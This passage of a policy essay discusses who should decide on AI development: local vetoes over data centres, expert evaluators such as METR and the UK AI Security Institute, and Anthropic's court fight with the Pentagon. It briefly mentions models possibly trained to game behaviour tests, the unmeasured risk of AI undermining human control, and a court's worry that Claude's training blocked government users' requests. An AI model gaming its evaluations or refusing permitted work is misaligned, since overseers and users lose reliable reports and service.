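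As compensation, Memphis has agreed to spend a quarter of the tax revenue from Colossus within five miles of the site. That came to $3.3 million in the 2026 fiscal year, of which the council planned to spend $1.4 million on home repairs and other housing needs. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, so the neighbourhood fund was less than four months' revenue from a single megawatt. Not all of that revenue is profit, but the company could clearly afford to pay more.

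### Stargate in Saline Township

In Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, elected officials sided with the objectors and said no. It made little difference.

The developer, Related Digital, wanted to build on farmland, so unlike xAI it needed the township to rezone the site. In September 2025 the board refused by 4 votes to 1. Two days later the developer and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning. Michigan law bars local governments from completely excluding a land use for which there is a demonstrated need. The township settled in October, and the project went ahead under a court-approved agreement that included about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local purposes. OpenAI and Oracle did not announce until the end of that month that the site would be part of Stargate, their programme of giant data centres.

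The board seemed to hold a veto, but the developer could challenge it in court, and the small township had little money for a legal fight. The veto still gave the township something to bargain with. The $14 million was a price for dropping its refusal, though the threat of losing in court probably kept that price down.

Construction was under way by June 2026. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reported that about 700 union workers would build the 250-acre campus. By July, the estimated cost had passed $43 billion and Oracle wanted a 12-year tax abatement, according to *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* (Braddock, 2026). *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* (Gardner, 2026) valued the proposal at $147 million a year.

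On July 14 the board, which had opposed the project ten months earlier, unanimously approved the abatement but capped the tax break at the project's original cost of $4.8 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*. By then the board was deciding only the terms for the data centre, not whether to have one, so the vote is little evidence of whether the township consented.

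### Moratoria and the governments above them

Other places have tried to act before a developer arrives. *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported in August that the number of data centre moratoria had grown rapidly across the country. This is consistent with Annenberg's surveys, which found rising opposition to local data centres that summer.

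Most of the bans are short. Tulsa adopted a nine-month ban but exempted a project already proposed, according to OK Energy Today's *Tulsa adopts moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Knoxville's council supported the mayor's request for a one-year ban, the city announced in *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Charlotte imposed a ban in June and in October extended it as far as October 2027, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A temporary ban gives a council time to write rules on noise, water and zoning before anyone applies to build, without committing it to refuse data centres permanently.

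Local people don't all want the bans, either. Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the city passed a 182-day moratorium by 7 votes to 1 over the objections of a pipefitters' union representative, who feared for the city's economy. In Jackson, Mississippi, a councilman who voted against a six-month pause thought data centres could repair the city's budget, the Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported. Cheyenne's council rejected a 12-month moratorium by a wide margin after hours of angry testimony. In *Full Speed Ahead For Cheyenne Data Centers As Council Rejects Moratorium*, Meadows (2026) quotes one resident who told the council, "The people who put you in your position are terrified." In October 2026, Van Buren Township, Michigan, approved the site plan for a one-gigawatt Google data centre, House (2026) reported in *Township vote paves way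 for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*.

Local opposition has stopped or delayed some projects. Nashville went furthest, halting a data centre near the city's zoo and agreeing to take the land by compulsory purchase. The developer sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case, but the company planned to try again.

A town's power to refuse ultimately comes from its state, which can take it away. The Memphis Flyer reports that one Tennessee senator plans a bill to guarantee local governments the power to approve or reject data centres, partly because the legislature might restrict that power instead. The federal government has mostly favoured building data centres. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for them. When the Justice Department intervened for xAI a year later, it argued that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten innovation and national security.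 In support, a Pentagon official gave a sworn statement that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon was not a neutral witness, because it was also an xAI customer with a contract worth up to $200 million.

### What companies promise host communities

Companies have responded to the opposition with promises, and the most specific ones are about electricity bills. In January 2026 OpenAI promised that its Stargate sites would cover their own energy costs so that they would not raise local prices. The next month Anthropic made a more detailed promise to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to cover increases in consumers' bills that its demand caused. Oracle has promised to pay its own electricity costs in Saline and invest in battery storage, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource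 Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026).

These promises are valuable but hard for a resident to check. A household's bill can rise because of storms, fuel prices or a new data centre, and somebody has to estimate how much each contributed. If the company makes that estimate, it is judging whether it kept its own promises.

Oracle's promise about water is easier to verify. It plans a closed cooling system at Saline that it would fill only once, so a meter would show any heavy use later. Microsoft, which hosts many of OpenAI's models, promised in January to return more water than it withdraws in the districts where it operates. In the autumn, campaigners in Memphis were still asking xAI for a schedule and completion date for its water recycling plant.

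Promises of jobs tend to mix temporary work with permanent work. An xAI vice president told Mississippi's permit board that the company had already created thousands of jobs, a count that included construction. Leaders in Effingham County, Georgia, where OpenAI plans a $20 billion campus, hope for up to 1,000 permanent jobs and enough revenue to abolish the county's property tax on homes, according to Bryan County News' *OpenAI plans $20B data center in Effingham County*. Tax breaks can offset much of that kind of revenue. Microsoft has promised not to ask towns for property tax breaks, while Oracle sought and got an abatement in Saline.

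The companies promise much less about consent. OpenAI has offered to draw up a plan for each site with local input, which gives residents a right to be heard, but none of these promises commits a company to leaving if the community refuses. Microsoft did drop a plan in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in 2025 after residents objected, and the AI company Deep Green withdrew its proposal for downtown Lansing in April 2026. But both companies chose to withdraw, so other towns can't rely on the same outcome.

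A lab would not have to lose very much by promising to leave. It would lose time and whatever it had spent on the site, but it could build somewhere that wanted the tax revenue. If no town would accept a data centre, the lab would have important evidence of how unwelcome it was.

### Can a few people block benefits for everyone?

Critics of local vetoes argue that a data centre's benefits, such as cheaper services or faster medical research, are spread thinly across many people, while the harms fall mostly on the neighbours. If every town has a veto, they may all refuse, and everyone could end up worse off, including the towns. Housing has long had this problem, because most people in a city may want more homes, but the residents of each street would rather have them built elsewhere. A veto also lets a few people hold out for a payment far larger than any harm they would suffer.

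This is a good argument against a veto for anyone who merely dislikes a project, but a weaker one against a veto for people who would suffer serious harm. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving painful shocks during a World Cup match. Scanlon thought the station must interrupt the broadcast to rescue him, however many people were watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. Similarly, a slightly better chatbot for millions of people doesn't justify leaving a family's children sick or sleepless. Scanlon's reasoning applies less clearly when some of those people would gain a cure.

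The people who bear the harm are often the least able to escape it. Companies look for cheap industrial land, and poorer people tend to live beside it. Gaffney describes Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant with her husband and their children. The noise keeps the children up at night. The couple pay roughly $500 a month for their house. Her husband makes $21 an hour from landscaping, and she doubts they could afford to live anywhere else.

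Unequal siting does not straightforwardly support a local veto, though. Residents of rich towns have lawyers and time to attend hearings, so they would use their vetoes more effectively, and developers would move on to places like Southaven. Strict limits on noise and pollution everywhere, money for legal help, and hearings held near the people concerned would each protect Logsdon better. A veto makes most sense where a project would break such limits, because people's right to that protection should not depend on a vote.

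Even if the law does not require it, a lab could measure air quality and noise before it builds, publish the results, and refuse to run turbines that regulators have exempted only because they sit on trailers.

### Workers and users affected by a release

A model's release has no neighbours in the ordinary sense, but it does affect some people far more than others.

Workers may lose their livelihoods if a model can do their jobs. Their employers decide whether to replace them, so workers have had more success bargaining with employers than with labs. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They succeeded because they had a strong union, which most translators and call-centre staff lack.

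Occupations should not each have a veto over models that could replace them. Hardly any useful technology would pass, and patients and customers have interests too. Workers have a better claim to early warning and to compensation, such as the wage insurance that Amodei has proposed. A lab can give the warning, because it knows months before anyone else what its next model can do. It can't fund wage insurance for a whole country, but it could support a tax to pay for it.

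Users can leave, which gives them some influence without a vote. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, the many users who had become attached to the model protested so loudly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In February 2026 OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT anyway. The users had influence but no veto, and that seems about right. A company should not have to maintain a product forever because some of its customers love it.

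People who never use a model can't avoid its risks by quitting it. For example, if a model is good at finding security flaws, a hospital with old software is at risk from anyone who has access to that model, wherever they are.

### Publics outside the lab's home country

That hospital may be in Portugal or Kenya, where people can't vote in American elections. Fung and Gray describe people in this position, who feel entitled to a say in a democracy's decisions because those decisions profoundly affect them, but who have no way to exercise it because the system is based on territory.

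The European Union's AI Act partly solves this problem for Europeans. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, and can test the model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the rules. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU, have it withdrawn, or order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National governments nominate the commissioners and the elected European Parliament approves them, so about 450 million people have an indirect say over a company in California.

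The all-subjected principle can easily support this arrangement, because the Act binds anyone who sells in Europe and Europeans help choose the people who make the law. The all-affected principle also supports it, but requires more. The Commission can act when a developer breaks the Act or its model poses a serious risk across the Union, but it can't block a model just because most Europeans dislike it or because it would put Portuguese translators out of work.

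Its power also depends on the lab wanting European customers. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU because it thought the rules were too uncertain. Withholding a model deprives Europeans of its benefits without removing all the risks, since a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack the hospital in Portugal. More often, a lab will want the European market enough to change its model, and may find it simpler to make the same change everywhere.

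Kenyans might benefit from a safeguard that Europeans obtained, but they would have had no part in choosing it. Their own government has less leverage over a lab because Kenya is a much smaller market. If a lab accepts that people at risk should at least be heard, it has the most reason to consult those whose governments cannot make it listen. It could do this before a release and publish what it changed as a result.

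## The case for deferring to expert bodies

Finding out whether a lab's new model could break into a hospital's computers takes specialists, a lot of computing power and access to the model before its release. A hospital manager in Kenya could tell the lab how long the wards can run without those computers but, like most voters and members of Congress, couldn't say whether the model could break in.

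Supporters of deferring to expert bodies argue that the experts' view should settle disagreements between the public and the government, because whether a model is dangerous is a technical question and a wrong answer may be permanent. A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. The public may learn from its mistakes, but learning would help little if the first one caused a pandemic.

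### Rule by the knowledgeable

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends this view in *Against Democracy* (2016). He imagines a jury that convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence, or without understanding it. The defendant has a strong complaint even if the verdict is correct. Brennan thinks the same is true of government, and that nobody should have to submit to high-stakes decisions made incompetently. Like Fishkin, he thinks voters have little reason to study the issues, and he concludes that electorates are often incompetent. AI seems to be a good example, since people in the Rutgers survey knew so little about it.

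Brennan would replace democracy with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, if it turned out to work better. One version he discusses keeps ordinary elections but adds a council of people who have passed demanding tests. The council can veto laws but can't make them. A similar council for AI could forbid any release it judged too dangerous, but could not order a lab to release anything.

David Estlund, the philosopher who coined the word "epistocracy" for rule by the knowledgeable, rejects it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them than others. But he thinks it is a fallacy to infer that those people should be in charge. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. For example, a doctor may correctly judge that a patient drinks too much, but that doesn't entitle the doctor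 to lock up the patient's alcohol.

Estlund argues that power over other people needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept, even if some people don't actually accept it. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify. Any particular group of experts will find this test hard to pass. Someone can grant that educated voters know more and still suspect that they share a bias, perhaps one nobody has identified yet, that outweighs their knowledge. Estlund thinks this suspicion is reasonable enough to defeat a plan to give the educated more votes.

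AI evaluators face a similar suspicion. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Other critics might suspect the opposite bias, since people who choose a career in AI risk may tend to exaggerate it.

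Brennan replies to Estlund that he need only show that incompetent people are not entitled to rule, not that experts are. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats majority rule as the default. But it only disqualifies the voters, and an expert body such as METR would still need an argument for taking their place.

A legislature can justify deference to an expert body by giving that body legal authority. Nobody elected the scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, but the agency can keep a medicine off the market because Congress gave it that power and set the standard it applies. Congress has given no expert body comparable power over frontier models.

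Estlund's objection also seems weaker when a lab follows experts voluntarily, since nobody is ruling the lab. But the hospital in Kenya would still have to bear the consequences of any release the experts approved, and its manager could ask what gave the experts that authority.

### Experts on the facts, others on the risk

Many people who accept Estlund's point still want experts to have the last word on what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm, while voters or their representatives decide how much risk is acceptable. This compromise is close to Christiano's division between aims and means. In 1983 the National Research Council recommended a similar division to American regulators, advising them to keep the scientific assessment of a risk distinct from the decision about what to do.

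The philosopher Richard Rudner challenged the idea that experts can settle factual questions without making value judgments in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and let other people decide how to act on them.

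Jeffrey's solution works for risks that experts can quantify, but they mostly can't quantify the risk that humans lose control of AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Labs publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game those tests.

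### A value judgement inside a technical finding

Hacking is easier to measure, so the compromise is more likely to work there. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The rating also applies if the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

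The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has supplied some of the relevant facts. It spent five months working with a security firm to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were "Critical".

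Nobody would put those findings to a vote, but somebody had to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened". According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the simulated company had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A sceptic could say that a network without defenders is not hardened. By Rudner's argument, how much weight to give this objection depends partly on whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed danger.

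Setting the burden of proof also involves a value judgement. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level and stepped up its testing of safeguards. A company that required proof of danger before acting would not have changed anything in response to the same evidence.

The most important value judgement came after OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", when it decided to launch the model anyway in November with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the models with those safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show what the public can do with the models. Suppose another test found that attackers got past the safeguards once in 10,000 attempts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm hospitals might suffer and how much network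 defenders gain from the model. An expert on hacking can help estimate both but has no special standing to weigh one against the other.

So the compromise still holds, as long as experts are open about the choices behind their findings. But the labs have taken the role it reserves for the public, because they write their own thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy.

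### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

Even if a lab chooses the threshold, outsiders can check whether the lab has applied it honestly. METR did this with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which concerns how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this threshold. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its size, questions and framing.

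Anthropic said publicly in its August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speed-up of just under two times, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

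In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. Readers of the public version alone could not have known how close the judgment was. On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not fully concede METR's point.

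METR had also spent eleven weeks studying the speed-up itself. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

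The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on commercial grounds and because rivals could use the details to speed up their own research. If he is right, full publication might have worsened the race that Amodei wants to slow. But the redactions mean outsiders have to trust people who saw evidence they did not, as Lafont warned about citizen panels.

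Congress could see the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

### Who pays, who publishes and who can say no

METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier lab employees, although the companies give it free use of their models. It lists foundations, individual donors and the AI Security Institute among its supporters, and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office.

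METR depends on AI labs for access, and the terms have varied. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. For a review published in October, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. For the study of the speed-up, METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something.

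Anthropic could still narrow what METR looked at. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

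The embedded evaluators have better access. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

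Amodei has compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates their power, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. As Gyges points out, Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. But he goes too far in calling the arrangement close to an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has twice publicly disputed Anthropic's account of its own risks, which most companies don't allow invited outsiders to do.

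The AI Security Institute is more secure, because British taxpayers fund it and it belongs to a government department. But it has no power to stop a release either. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and the institute published its findings on December 1. The results may have helped OpenAI prepare its safeguards, but outsiders saw them too late to use them in arguing against the launch.

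### Whose forecasts came true

A lab planning beyond its current model needs forecasts, and experts have not always been the best people to ask. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The least accurate came from the public and from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

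Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

This is a reason, though not a very strong one, to take people close to the technology seriously about what it will soon be able to do, even when they have something to sell. Anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress will look wise after eighteen months of it, but would look foolish in a slump. Predicting revenue is also different from predicting harm.

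Mowshowitz reports that METR's own staff also had not expected Anthropic's research to speed up much, and that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. They changed their minds after seeing the company's data. This suggests that a lab or a government will learn more by letting experts inspect the data than by asking them for predictions.

Being able to forecast accurately doesn't give anyone better values. A lab head who correctly predicts that AI will soon do most office work has no better claim than an office worker to say whether that would be a good thing. Someone could also predict the month in which AI will solve a famous mathematical problem without knowing whether that will be good for mathematics.

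### When the experts are also the people affected

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, think that the labs are harming mathematics. In September 2026 they published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, since solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

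The medallists know better than any lab whether a machine's proof helps mathematicians understand something. But the labs' campaign also affects the medallists' own work and standing, and their students' careers, so they are one of several groups with a stake in whether mathematics should advance more slowly for the sake of understanding. An engineer who needs a theorem might prefer the answer now and the understanding later. The medallists still have a strong claim to be heard, because the labs are changing a practice that mathematicians built.

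The labs have kept solving famous problems. About six weeks after the declaration, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company discussed its work in a post whose title acknowledged the medallists' goal, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). On the same day it released a proof of half of a Millennium Prize problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Five outside experts accepted that proof in November but complained that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. Experts did scrutinize OpenAI's results, but the medallists had objected to pursuing such results at all.

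### Advisers whom the lab appoints

Some labs choose their own expert critics. In October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members advise it on how its products affect people's mental health. On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council had unanimously opposed this plan at a meeting in January. Its members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find a way to access the feature. OpenAI delayed the feature but still intended to launch it. Later in March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

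The advisers got the result they wanted, but OpenAI probably did not defer to them. If it had, it would have dropped the plan in January. By March, some staff and investors had also raised concerns, the company's age-estimation system was misclassifying some children as adults, and the company was cutting back on side projects. OpenAI's council can only advise, whereas Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can at least elect directors.

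Members of an expert body could also resign, which can be awkward for a company. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans to develop Taser-armed drones, although its AI ethics board had advised against even a small trial. Within days, nine board members had resigned and Axon had paused the project.

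## The case for a lab's own judgement, including refusing the government

The Axon board members could not stop the drones, but they resigned rather than share responsibility for them. A company can likewise decline to build or sell something it thinks is wrong, whatever the public or the government wants.

The argument for letting a lab use its own judgement, even to refuse the government, is that people who make a dangerous thing are responsible for the uses they can foresee. They can't pass that responsibility on to a customer, even an elected government. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had sold the pesticide Zyklon B to the SS, because he knew the SS was using it to kill people. The SS was part of his own country's government, but that did not excuse him, and neither would a referendum in favour of the killings.

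Being able to foresee harm is not enough to make a seller responsible for it, since carmakers can foresee that some buyers will drive drunk. A seller is more responsible when it knows that a particular customer plans a particular harmful use, or knows of a defect the customer may overlook. A lab often knows of such defects because it has trained and tested the model.

Sellers are also normally free to turn down a sale. An architect who objects to the death penalty can decline to design an execution chamber, even in a state where most voters support executions.

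### Rawls and the UN Guiding Principles

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined conscientious refusal as not complying with a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order. One example is a pacifist who will not serve in the army. Rawls distinguished this from civil disobedience, in which people break the law publicly to persuade the majority to change a law or policy. Someone who refuses on grounds of conscience may not be trying to persuade anybody.

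Rawls defended conscripts who refuse to fight in a particular war because it is unjust, since they appeal to principles of justice that their fellow citizens can share. He did not think the law could excuse every conscientious refusal, however.

A company that declines a contract needs less justification than Rawls's pacifist, because nobody has legally ordered it to sell. But Rawls was writing about individuals. When a chief executive refuses on a company's behalf, the refusal also binds employees and shareholders who may disagree.

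Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company should avoid contributing to human rights abuses and try to prevent abuses directly linked to its products through its business relationships. If it has too little influence over a customer to prevent an abuse, it should consider ending the relationship. This responsibility goes beyond obeying national law and applies whether or not governments meet their own obligations.

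The principles are not legally binding, but a company that accepts them can't treat legality as a sufficient reason to supply something. In 2026, the Pentagon came close to asking Anthropic to do that.

### The contract and the two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). By January 2026 the military's terms of use allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.

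Those terms had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for attack and launch a strike by itself. But Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Amodei said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

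A manufacturer is well placed to give the first reason. The second is a judgement about whether the law is adequate, on which Anthropic has no special standing. It can decline a sale without such standing, but would need it to tell the Pentagon which surveillance to conduct with another company's product.

The exclusions were also narrower than the UN principles would suggest. Anthropic's surveillance clause protected only Americans, although foreigners also have a right to privacy.

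### From negotiation to blacklist

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. When he met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had other vendors who would never hold a veto over his department.

He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might be open to sabotage or tampering. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies the country needs, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

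Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

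The negotiations had not quite ended. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because disputes under the 2018 statute go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures later that month and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

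The statute before her covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in his four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave detailed evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. Instead, the government argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws and that it no longer trusted the company.

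Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She thought their other actions were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a threat, and the government later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

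She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she did not find that Anthropic had a right to the Pentagon's business.

### The appeals court divides

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, 2 to 1, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 statute covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that this training had blocked government users' requests more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would do what the military needed.

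The majority did not think Anthropic's motives mattered. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that the company acted "with noble intentions". The argument that Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model did not persuade him either, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would shape each of them in training. On free speech, he held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

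Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she thought Congress meant deceptive acts intended to subvert a system, not a contractor's honest enforcement of limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

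The majority has a point that "any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary", but its reading of the other words seems too broad. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than skilful control, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. By those definitions, almost any software company that enforces a licence could be a supply-chain risk.

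The majority's practical worry is that Claude's training might lead it to refuse an order at a bad moment, whatever the contract allowed. That worry is also separate from the two exclusions. The government conceded something similar in California, where it argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. Lin inferred that accepting "all lawful uses" would not have saved the company. If she was right, refusing that clause probably doesn't fully explain the designation.

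On October 13 Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

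### "Unelected tech executives"

The administration's argument was about democracy as much as security. Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF and the tremendous leaders I appoint". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the fate of the armed forces.

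Voters can remove a president who misuses the military but can't remove Amodei. Soldiers may also die if a tool fails during an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, takes a more moderate position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a company keeping control over lawful military uses of its product while the military depends on it as a supplier.

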